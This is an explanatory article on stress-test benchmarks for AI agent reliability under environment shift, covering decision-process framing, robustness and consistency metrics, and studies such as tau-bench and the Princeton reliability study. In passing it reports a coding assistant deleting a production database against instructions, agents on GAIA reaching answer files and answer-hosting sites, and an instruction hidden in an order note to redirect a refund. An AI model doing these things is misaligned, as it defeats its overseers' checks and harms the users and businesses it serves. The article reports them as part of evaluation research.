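# Stress-test benchmarks for the reliability of AI agents when their environment changes

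## What environment shift is and where it enters an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is anything a program can run for the model, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and runs the calls. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on the result. In most benchmarks for tool use, according to *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), requests are well formed, no two tools are easy to confuse, tool descriptions stay the same, and every call gets a predictable response. None of these conditions lasts long in working software.

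Environment shift is any difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested an agent and those in which people use it. A stress-test benchmark creates such differences on purpose. Its designers take a task, apply a perturbation (one controlled change) and compare the perturbed run with a clean run, in which the agent attempts the original task.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to return a water bottle for a refund. A customer-service agent handles the request in a loop. It receives text, chooses an action, and receives the resulting text. It asks who the customer is, looks up the order, and reads that the bottle cost $54.04 and has arrived. It checks the request against the shop's return policy and asks the customer to confirm. Then it calls the return tool with the order number, item number and payment method as arguments. The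 tool changes the order's status to "return requested", and the agent tells the customer the refund amount.

The example is slightly simplified from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The retail half of the benchmark has 115 tasks, a database of 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can alter the database. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the single final state allowed by the task's annotation, and that the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Because only these checks count, Yao and colleagues point out, an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing the return without the customer's confirmation.

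### The loop as a decision process

The standard mathematical model for this kind of loop is the Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the world can be in. For the refund agent, a state includes the contents of the database, what the customer wants, how each tool really works and whether each service is running.
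- A is the set of actions. The agent can call a tool, which means giving the tool's name and its arguments, or send the customer a message.
- T is the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. When the return tool runs, the order's status changes.
- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

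"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of them. A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A refund task in *τ-bench* gives one reward at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Without discounting, the expected sum is therefore the probability of success, which a benchmark's accuracy figure estimates.

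A Markov decision process assumes that the agent can always see the full state. The refund agent cannot see what the customer is thinking, and it can access the database only through tools. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′. For the refund agent, an observation is text made up of the customer's messages, the list of tools with their descriptions, and whatever the tools have returned.

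An agent that can observe only part of its environment needs memory. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Their solution is to keep a belief state, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, and update it after every step. A language-model agent normally chooses its next action from the history of the conversation and tool calls, which its scaffold puts into the prompt, rather than from an explicit belief state.

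*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of *τ-bench*, notes that the benchmark's database tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always has the same effect. Only the simulated customer's replies vary. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can cope with a tool that changes, such as a return tool that works one day and fails the next.

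### Measuring the gap

Engineers in robotics met the problem long before there were language-model agents. They often train a robot's policy in a simulator, because real trials are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, and then find that the robot performs worse on real hardware. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, a survey of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

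G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ is any measure of performance, the subscript s stands for the simulator and r for the real environment. The measure has to be the same on both sides. If a shop scored its agent by the final database in testing and by customer satisfaction in service, the difference would mix a change in the world with a change in the marking.

In an invented example, the refund agent completes 164 of 200 refunds correctly in the test environment, so ψ_s = 0.82. The shop then audits 200 live requests with the same check and finds 128 correct, so ψ_r = 0.64. The gap is 0.82 − 0.64 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points, which is a loss of about 22% of the agent's tested performance.

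G(π) measures the size of the loss but doesn't identify its cause. A stress test replaces the real environment with a test environment that has one known change, and reports the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy. Suppose the refund agent falls from 82% to 70% when the return tool times out. Timeouts may explain far fewer than 12 of the 18 points lost in service, because the test may produce a timeout in every run, as Zhou and colleagues do in their tests of tool errors, while live customers meet one in ten times. At that rate, and with the same damage per timeout, timeouts would lower accuracy in service by 1.2 points. Predicting G(π) therefore requires knowing how often something goes wrong, as well as how fragile the agent is when it does, which the robustness gap measures.

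### One change in each channel

A shift can enter the agent's loop through observation, action, transition or reward. A shift in any of these can make the refund task go wrong, even though the customer still wants the same thing.

When a customer misspells the product or the name on the account, the change is in the observation channel, because the order, policy, tools and correct action stay the same. An agent may silently correct the spelling, or it may copy the error into a search, get no result and tell the customer that no such order exists. Zhou and colleagues tie each perturbation in their benchmark to a bug report from real agent software or to a published study. In one report about LlamaIndex, a library for building agents, a misspelling in a user's text turned up in the name of the tool that the agent tried to call, and the component that routes the calls crashed.

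Next, the shop connects a second payment provider, whose software registers a tool with the same name as the return tool but different arguments. This changes the action channel, because the agent now has a different set of tools to choose from. If it picks by name alone, it may send the order number to a tool that doesn't use it. Sometimes the failure comes before the agent chooses a tool. In another report that Zhou and colleagues cite, OpenAI's software kit for agents froze after two tool servers registered the same name.

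A timeout belongs to the transition channel. The agent makes the right call with the right arguments but receives a message that the tool has timed out, and the return may or may not have gone through. A careful agent would check the order's status and repeat the call only if nothing had changed. A careless one might announce a refund that never happened or ask the customer to try again later. The scaffold matters too. LangChain, a widely used framework, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool.

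Finally, the payment provider begins to charge the shop five dollars for every instant refund, while the ordinary refund stays free. The customer gets the money either way, so a test that checks only whether the refund is correct gives both choices full marks, even though the instant refund is now worse for the shop. This is a shift in the reward channel, and unlike the misspelling, it changes which action is best. The agent can respond only if the fee appears in the text it receives, such as the tool's description. For this reason Zhou and colleagues speak of changes to "reward-relevant metadata", and in practice the agent learns about a new reward through an observation.

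The channels also differ in how their tests are built. A designer can write typos, duplicate tools and fee notices into a task before the run begins. A timeout has to happen during the run, so the benchmark's software must intercept the agent's call and return an error instead of the real result.

### Randomness, difficulty and attacks

An agent can fail a perturbed task for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, most commonly chance. In *τ-bench*, repeated runs of a task start from the same instructions and database but unfold differently, because the language models playing the agent and the user choose their words with some randomness. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. With such an agent, one success on the original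 task and one failure on the perturbed version are very weak evidence that the perturbation had an effect. A tester has to repeat both conditions, or remove the randomness from the model's choices, as Zhou and colleagues did. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore treat consistency, which is how alike an agent's results are under identical conditions, separately from robustness, which concerns changed conditions.

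Changing the environment is different from making the task harder. Returning three items from two orders, paid for with different cards, takes more work than returning one water bottle, so a drop in accuracy reflects the agent's skill at long tasks. A misspelt request to return the water bottle does not change the work required. Some perturbations do add work, however, such as a timeout, which requires at least one recovery step, or a new fee, which requires a comparison that the original task did not. Test designers therefore have to decide how much extra work a perturbation may add.

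Deliberate attacks can use the same channels. Someone could hide an instruction in an order note to send the refund to another card, and the agent would read it as text, just as it reads a typo. Typos and outages occur at some rate regardless of how the agent behaves, so averaging over them makes sense. An attacker looks for the wording that does the most harm and tries another when the first stops working, so the worst case matters more than the average. Rabanser and colleagues measure only natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks, but other authors separate them less strictly.

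### The proposal to borrow from robotics

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these failures are one familiar problem. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, and the language models inside agents are the main example. Liu and colleagues criticize agent researchers for "reinventing the wheel" by studying typos, confusing tools and failing services as if these were new phenomena, when robotics researchers have spent years on the difference between a tidy simulator and an untidy world. They treat the benchmark as the simulator and deployment as reality. They adopt the definition of G(π) and trace it to differences in the four channels, following the arrangement Da and colleagues had used for robotics. The table gives their main pairs.

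| Channel | Robotics | Tool-using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, delayed or partial sensor data; simulated images unlike camera images | Typos, paraphrases, requests in other languages, errors in transcribed speech |
| Action | Simplified controls in the simulator; real motors that are imprecise and slow to respond | Duplicate tools, near-identical tools, wrong or missing parameter descriptions |
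| Transition | Simulated physics that differ from real dynamics | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
| Reward | A simulated objective that omits part of the real one | Cost and delay missing from the score; misleading tool names; hidden fees |

They conclude from this that the field should adopt a common vocabulary, so that different groups' results on, say, timeouts are comparable, and agree on standard stress tests that change each channel in a controlled way. In their worked example, which concerns the observation channel, a model understands a request in Chinese or Hindi but copies words from it into a tool that accepts only English values.

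The paper is an agenda and reports no new experiment. The best support for sorting by channel comes from Zhou and colleagues, who applied 22 perturbations to single-turn tasks and tested 21 models. On average, accuracy fell by less than 5 points when observations changed, but by roughly 30 when transitions changed and 40 when reward information changed. A single overall robustness score would have hidden that difference. However, the evidence is not independent of the framework, because Hua Wei of Arizona State University is an author of the survey, the proposal and the benchmark.

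The analogy also fits some parts better than others. Da and colleagues define the gap for a policy learned in the simulator, as is normal for a robot. A shop's agent usually runs on a general language model trained on a vast range of other material, and the benchmark only tests it. G(π) then compares two test conditions, so a large gap need not mean that training was too narrow. Some pairs in the table also match only loosely. Liu and colleagues count delay as an action problem for robots, while an agent's timeouts appear under transitions. The four channels can still be used to describe a test, but these differences weaken the inference that a remedy from robotics will work on agents because the problem has the same form.

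The remedy they most want to borrow is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator widely during training, rather than making it as realistic as possible, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with random textures, lighting, clutter and camera positions. It was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated images. For a robot that acts, the training objective becomes average performance over many simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that engineers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random variations cover the real conditions. Da and colleagues report that heavy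 randomisation can destabilise training, and that some groups therefore increase it gradually.

Zhou and colleagues tried the idea on a small language model with 3 billion parameters. They replaced its clean training examples with perturbed ones from the observation, action and reward channels. Accuracy under clean conditions hardly changed. The drop in accuracy under changed reward information shrank from 45 to 33 points, and the drop under tool errors, which they had deliberately left out of the training, shrank from about 32 to 23. The drop from duplicate and similar tools stayed at about 14 points, even though the training had included them.

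## What reliability means and how it is scored

The robustness gap compares an agent's average accuracy under two sets of conditions. A shop that plans to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs to know more than that: whether the agent would decide the same case the same way tomorrow, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do. Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, group these concerns into four dimensions that recur in safety standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial plants:

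- Consistency: the agent gets similar results when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps its performance when conditions change.
- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety: its failures do limited harm. This is a narrow use of the word, which leaves out the question of whether an agent has the right goals.

Reliability engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system runs without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for agents, because the field has no agreed list of conditions and no single notion of failure. They instead measure behaviour with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

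### Repeating the same task

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The score for the task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly.

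If the refund agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Two other common metrics are pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one does. When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these are pᵏ and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For five attempts by this agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. Pass@5 is useful to a programmer who can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works. A shop serving five customers with the same request needs pass^5, since each customer gets a single attempt.

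An agent that fails every time has p = 0 and an outcome consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, to separate repeatability from ability, but it makes the score uninformative without accuracy beside it. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten others.

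Average accuracy does not determine consistency either. One agent might have an 80% chance of success on every task, while another always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the second agent has an outcome consistency of 1, and its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.80. The shop could identify the 20 tasks the second agent fails and give them to staff, which it cannot do with an agent that fails at random. Real agents fall between these two cases. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task in *τ-bench*, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, which implies that it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

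The Princeton study used five runs per task, which give only a rough reading. An agent whose true success rate is 80% on every task would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because five runs often agree more closely than the true rate implies. The Princeton group says it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate a wider population. It adopted this approach after readers found a mistake in the original formula, which used a variance estimate too large for this purpose and so gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. *New Paper*, the post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that announced the preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The dashboard now gives 0.55 to 0.87, although the group has also changed the list of models and repaired its scaffold since then.

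Agents can also reach the same result by different routes, which makes their work harder to audit. Two trajectory metrics compare successful runs of a task, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. A resource metric falls as cost, running time and the number of calls vary more between runs. The consistency dimension gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources.

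### Three ways to express a loss

For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under a perturbation by clean accuracy, and cap the result at 1:

R = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

They calculate this clamped ratio separately for injected faults, for changes in the format of data and tools, and for reworded instructions, and then average the three. Other researchers report the robustness gap or the relative loss. If an agent's score falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the gap is 15 points, the relative loss is 15/70, or 21%, and the clamped ratio is 0.79. The gap is the number of additional requests per hundred that will fail at the shop, and the relative loss is that number as a share of the requests that used to work. The clamped ratio is 1 minus the relative loss, unless the agent improves.

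All three can mislead when clean accuracy is low, as an agent that starts at 0.10 shows.

| Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Robustness gap | Relative loss | Clamped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 15 points | 21% | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 points | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −5 points | −50% | 1.00 |

The weak agent's accuracy falls from 0.10 to 0.05, so the gap makes it look three times as robust as the strong agent, even though it has lost half its accuracy. Its gap could never exceed 10 points. The relative loss corrects for this but magnifies chance variation when clean accuracy is low. In a test with 20 tasks, the difference between 0.10 and 0.05 is a single task. The relative loss and the ratio are undefined when clean accuracy is zero.

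Clamping the ratio at 1 biases the score downward. Suppose a perturbation has no effect on the weak agent, whose baseline accuracy is 0.10, but by chance its perturbed accuracy is 0.05 in one test and 0.15 in the next. The unclamped ratios, 0.5 and 1.5, average to the correct value of 1, while the clamped ratios, 0.5 and 1, average 0.75. A clamped score of 1.00 can also mean very little when baseline accuracy is low. On the Princeton dashboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy and the agent with 80.0% both have a fault robustness of 1.00, although the first had far less accuracy to lose.

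The choice of measure also affects comparisons between benchmarks. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which perturbs tasks from two existing agent benchmarks, reports an average relative loss of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Toolathlon shows the larger loss once the drop in accuracy is divided by clean accuracy, which is lower on Toolathlon.

### How much of a gap is chance

*AgentPerturb* uses 25 tasks from each base benchmark, while Zhou and colleagues use 199 in total. The number of tasks limits how small a change in accuracy each can detect. If an agent's true success rate is p and the tester draws n tasks at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.70, it is about 9 percentage points with 25 tasks and 3 with 199. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the margins are about ±18 and ±6 points.

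The gap between clean and perturbed success rates includes the sampling error of both. Suppose the true rates are 0.70 and 0.55, and the tester uses different tasks for the clean and perturbed runs. The margin of error on the 15-point gap would be about ±27 points with 25 tasks in each set and ±9 with 199, so the smaller test could show no loss, or even a gain.

Pairing helps because it uses the same tasks on both sides. A task that the agent solves in both conditions, or fails in both, contributes nothing to the gap, so it no longer matters much whether the sample happened to contain many easy tasks. If b is the share of tasks that go from success to failure and c the share that go the other way, the gap is b − c and its standard error is

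√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

With b = 0.20 and c = 0.05, the gap is again 15 points, but the margin shrinks to about ±19 points with 25 tasks and ±7 with 199. Pairing narrows the margin about as much as doubling the number of tasks would. Even so, 25 paired tasks are too few to distinguish this gap from zero. Zhou and colleagues found an average gap of under 5 points for changed observations, which would be hard to establish for any single model even with 199 paired tasks.

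*AgentPerturb* partly compensates for this by running 12 perturbed versions of each task, or 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark. This makes the average over perturbations more stable, but each benchmark still has only 25 underlying tasks, and each loss is still measured against the same clean score. Of its ten models, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0% on clean APEX-Agents tasks, yet Qwen3.8-Max loses almost three times as much under perturbation. *AgentPerturb* takes this as evidence that clean scores do not reveal robustness. That may well be right, but a model whose clean score was high by chance will also look fragile under perturbation. Repeating the clean runs would show how much of the difference between the two models comes from chance in their clean scores.

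Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance on that task's score, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen. One run of 130 different tasks therefore gives a better estimate of performance on new tasks than five runs of 26.

### Confidence and harm

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Calibration measures how well these ratings match the results. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the tester sorts tasks into ten bins by confidence and finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The tester then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of tasks, and subtracts the average from 1 to get the calibration score.

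Suppose the refund agent handles 200 requests. It states 90% confidence on 120 of them and gets 96 (80%) right. It states 70% confidence on the other 80 and gets 40 (50%) right. The weighted error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

Discrimination measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates its correct decisions from its incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence can't help decide which refunds a person should check. The refund agent above scores about 0.67.

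The predictability dimension uses a third metric, the Brier score, which depends on both properties. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The refund agent scores 0.78. This metric partly depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always states its average success rate, a, as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), which rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%.

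Harm requires a judgement about severity. Among the incidents that motivated the study, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, a failure that an accuracy figure would count the same as a misnamed file. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each run and looks for violations of set rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight over the violating tasks, and the two combine as

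Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm score)

If 10 of the 200 refunds break a rule, eight with low severity and two with high, compliance is 0.95, the average weight is 0.4, the harm score is 0.6 and safety is 0.98. If the developer then fixes the eight low-severity violations, safety rises to 0.99, but the harm score falls to 0 because only the two high-severity violations are left in the average. The harm score is therefore a poor measure of progress by itself.

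Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a constraint, because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### What the Princeton study found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, and answering them may require web browsing, reading files and running code. The group used 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* and dropped the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The group turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

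For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A fault injector disrupted each call with probability 0.2, causing timeouts, server errors, rate limits and damaged responses. The environment tests renamed fields and parameters, changed date and time formats, and wrapped responses in an extra layer of structure.

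Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Across repeated attempts, they were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they performed them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, while discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

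Accuracy and reliability are measured in different units, so a flatter trend line for reliability does not by itself show that reliability is harder to improve. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a straight-line projection of the trend they first published would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject it because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Some of the small gain in reliability may also be the gain in accuracy counted again, because the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy once an agent is right more than half the time.

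Robustness scores were high. On the dashboard, fault robustness ranges from 0.81 to 1.00, with eight of the 15 agents at 1.00. Robustness to changed formats ranges from 0.82 to 1.00, and robustness to rewording from 0.76 to 0.96. One reason agents cope better with faults than with rewording is that the fault test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the software around a tool retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent as faults. Harsher tests elsewhere produce much larger losses. The group warns that its format changes cover only a small part of the changes that occur in real use, and omit database migrations and new versions of a tool's interface.

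Rewording had little effect on most leading models on *τ-bench*, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the open web may start in a different direction and make the error worse with every step. Consistency also varies by task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 on the two benchmarks, while its robustness scores are almost the same, at 0.95 and 0.97.

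The group had to fix its own test environment. Agents working on GAIA could open a file that contained the correct answer, could see the benchmark's name in file paths, and in many cases went straight to websites that host the answers. The final version prevents all of this. It still uses one scaffold per benchmark, and a scaffold with different retry rules, for example, could give the same models a different profile.

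### Varying repetition, wording and faults together

Rabanser and colleagues change one condition at a time, but a live agent may receive a badly worded request while a service is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) proposes measuring such combinations with a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ). This is the average pass^k over a set of tasks when the wording is changed with strength ε and tool calls fail at a rate set by λ. At ε = 0.1, the request contains changes such as synonyms, other date formats and reordered conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also includes paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, between 15% and 20% of calls fail. A program checks the final state of the database, so the agent may take different steps under perturbation as long as it books the same flight.

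The surface is useful for planning a test because the tester must state how often each task is repeated and how strong the changes are. The experiment behind it is small. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two scaffolds: ReAct, where it alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, where it also reviews its failures. With three levels of wording, two fault levels and two repeats, each model had 480 runs.

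In the paper's headline result, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% success at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. GPT-4o fell by slightly less, from 95.0% to 88.75%. Each percentage comes from 160 runs, so Gemini went from 155 successes to 141. The abstract describes the 96.9% as the success rate of single runs, while a caption labels it pass^2. Only the abstract's description fits, since no number of successful pairs in this design gives 96.9%. The 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, each run eight times, so two tasks that began failing in nearly all of their runs would account for the whole loss of 14 successes. The result is therefore weak evidence about wording in general.

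Because the percentages pool runs with and without faults, they cannot show whether bad wording and failing tools make each other worse, which is the main reason to measure a surface. Gupta reports a success rate of about 84% when the strongest wording changes and faults are combined. A separate test of individual fault types has even less data, with 80 runs per condition. Success was 98.75% with timeouts alone, 93.75% with rate limits alone and 96.25% with a mixture. Gupta suggests that variety in the faults may help agents adapt, but the mixture had just two more successful runs than rate limits alone.

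Gupta advises developers to expect 70% to 80% success in deployment from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This is a guess, because the experiment has no deployment data. Gupta also acknowledges the narrow range of models, the synthetic tasks and the small number of repeats (two). *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of reliability on long tasks, calls Gupta's paper the closest earlier work but criticizes it for covering only two models and only short tasks.

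### Would a capable enough agent need these scores?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured as agents improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. They consider this case irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. At any accuracy below 100%, they argue, it matters whether failures are confined to a known set of tasks or occur at random.

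For consistency, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but at 99% accuracy the lowest possible value is 0.96. The disagreement is then whether a shop can tolerate failures in the remaining 1% of cases if it cannot predict them. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that high-stakes autonomous work requires an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. For a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, 99% accuracy means 100 mistakes a month, and 99.999% means about one every ten months. Which rate is acceptable depends on how much a mistake costs. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming assistant that offers the same ideas every time is not much use.

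The objection is weakest for robustness, because even perfect accuracy on the clean test only shows how the agent performs under that test's conditions, such as a return tool that always works.

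## What existing benchmarks hold fixed and what they vary

Benchmark designers keep many conditions constant, such as a return tool that always works. Most agent benchmarks still contain some variation, because their tasks differ, the wording of their simulated customers varies, or the websites they use change between tests. Whether a score measures anything about environment shift depends on which of these differences the designers controlled.

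### Resetting the environment

The simplest approach is to start every attempt from the same state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes ThinkingBox-Bench, which has 507 tasks in five business domains. In one task, a traveller wants a quiet hotel room. Before each attempt, the software starts new copies of the tool servers and loads the same open support ticket and the same booking, which has no special requests. The agent can change these records only through the tools the task allows. A second language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference when the agent asks for it. At the end, a program compares the records with the required final state, so an agent that only claims to have added the request fails. The software then shuts the servers down so that nothing can carry over to the next attempt.

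Between attempts, only the words that the two language models happen to choose are different. The score can therefore show how consistent an agent is, and Microsoft gave each of its 12 models 20 attempts per task for this purpose. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate its pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all such groups that contain only successes. When n and k are both 20, it is 1 if every attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.36% of all its attempts. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 of the 507 tasks, which makes its pass^20 25.25%, and it never solved 45 tasks, which makes its pass@20 91.12%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both averaged about 38%, but Opus solved 13.81% of the tasks every time, against 3.16% for Kimi. Kimi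 solved more tasks at least once.

None of this tests a booking tool that changes or breaks. Microsoft attributes 77.5% of failed runs, averaged over models, to the agent not recovering from tool errors, unmet preconditions or lookups that found nothing. Microsoft describes no injected faults, so most of these errors probably began with a bad call by the agent, such as a lookup with the wrong reference, rather than with an unreliable service.

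Designers also have to remove some natural variety so that tasks can be marked automatically. *τ-bench* accepts only one final database state for each task. If the instructions for the simulated customer in a refund task did not name a payment method, the customer might choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and an agent that acted correctly both times would produce two different final states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the tasks with low success rates and rewrote unclear instructions. This editing removed ambiguity that real customers' requests can contain.

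### New tasks in the same environment

Another strategy is to keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to *τ-bench*, uses a program to generate telephone-support tasks. The customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools of their own, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer through the repair. Each task is built from blocks, and each block contains a function that creates a fault, a function that repairs it and a check that the phone works again. The program combines blocks, taking at most one from each of 15 groups. It then applies the faults and the repairs, and confirms that the checks pass only after the last repair.

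This procedure gives 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses a balanced sample of 114. The tasks test whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar faults, and the number of faults in a task roughly measures its difficulty. The agent's tools work the same way in every task, so if accuracy falls as the number of faults rises, the agent has trouble with longer repairs rather than with a changed environment.

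The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, mostly tests whether a model can write a correct function call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes how the benchmark uses a syntax tree to compare the call's structure with the expected one, which makes it possible to test thousands of functions without running them. BFCL's creators wrote some of the functions and requests, and users contributed others. The leaderboard labels the users' requests "live", although they involve no live service. These requests add wording that the designers did not choose, but each is a separate task with no unaltered version for comparison, so a lower score on them may come from the wording, the functions or the difficulty of the request.

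BFCL also changes some of the available tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which ran 4,441 of its test prompts, some prompts list only unsuitable functions, and a model passes only if it makes no call. BFCL's longer conversations use simulated services that remember earlier calls. They come in a base setting, which serves roughly as a clean run for comparison, and in versions with a missing function, missing parameters or a long context. ToolSandbox, another benchmark with a simulated user, also includes tasks that the agent cannot complete with what it has, and *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes the right response to them as asking instead of acting. But a missing tool changes the correct answer as well as the environment, so an agent that fails may have noticed that the tool was missing and still believed it had to call something.

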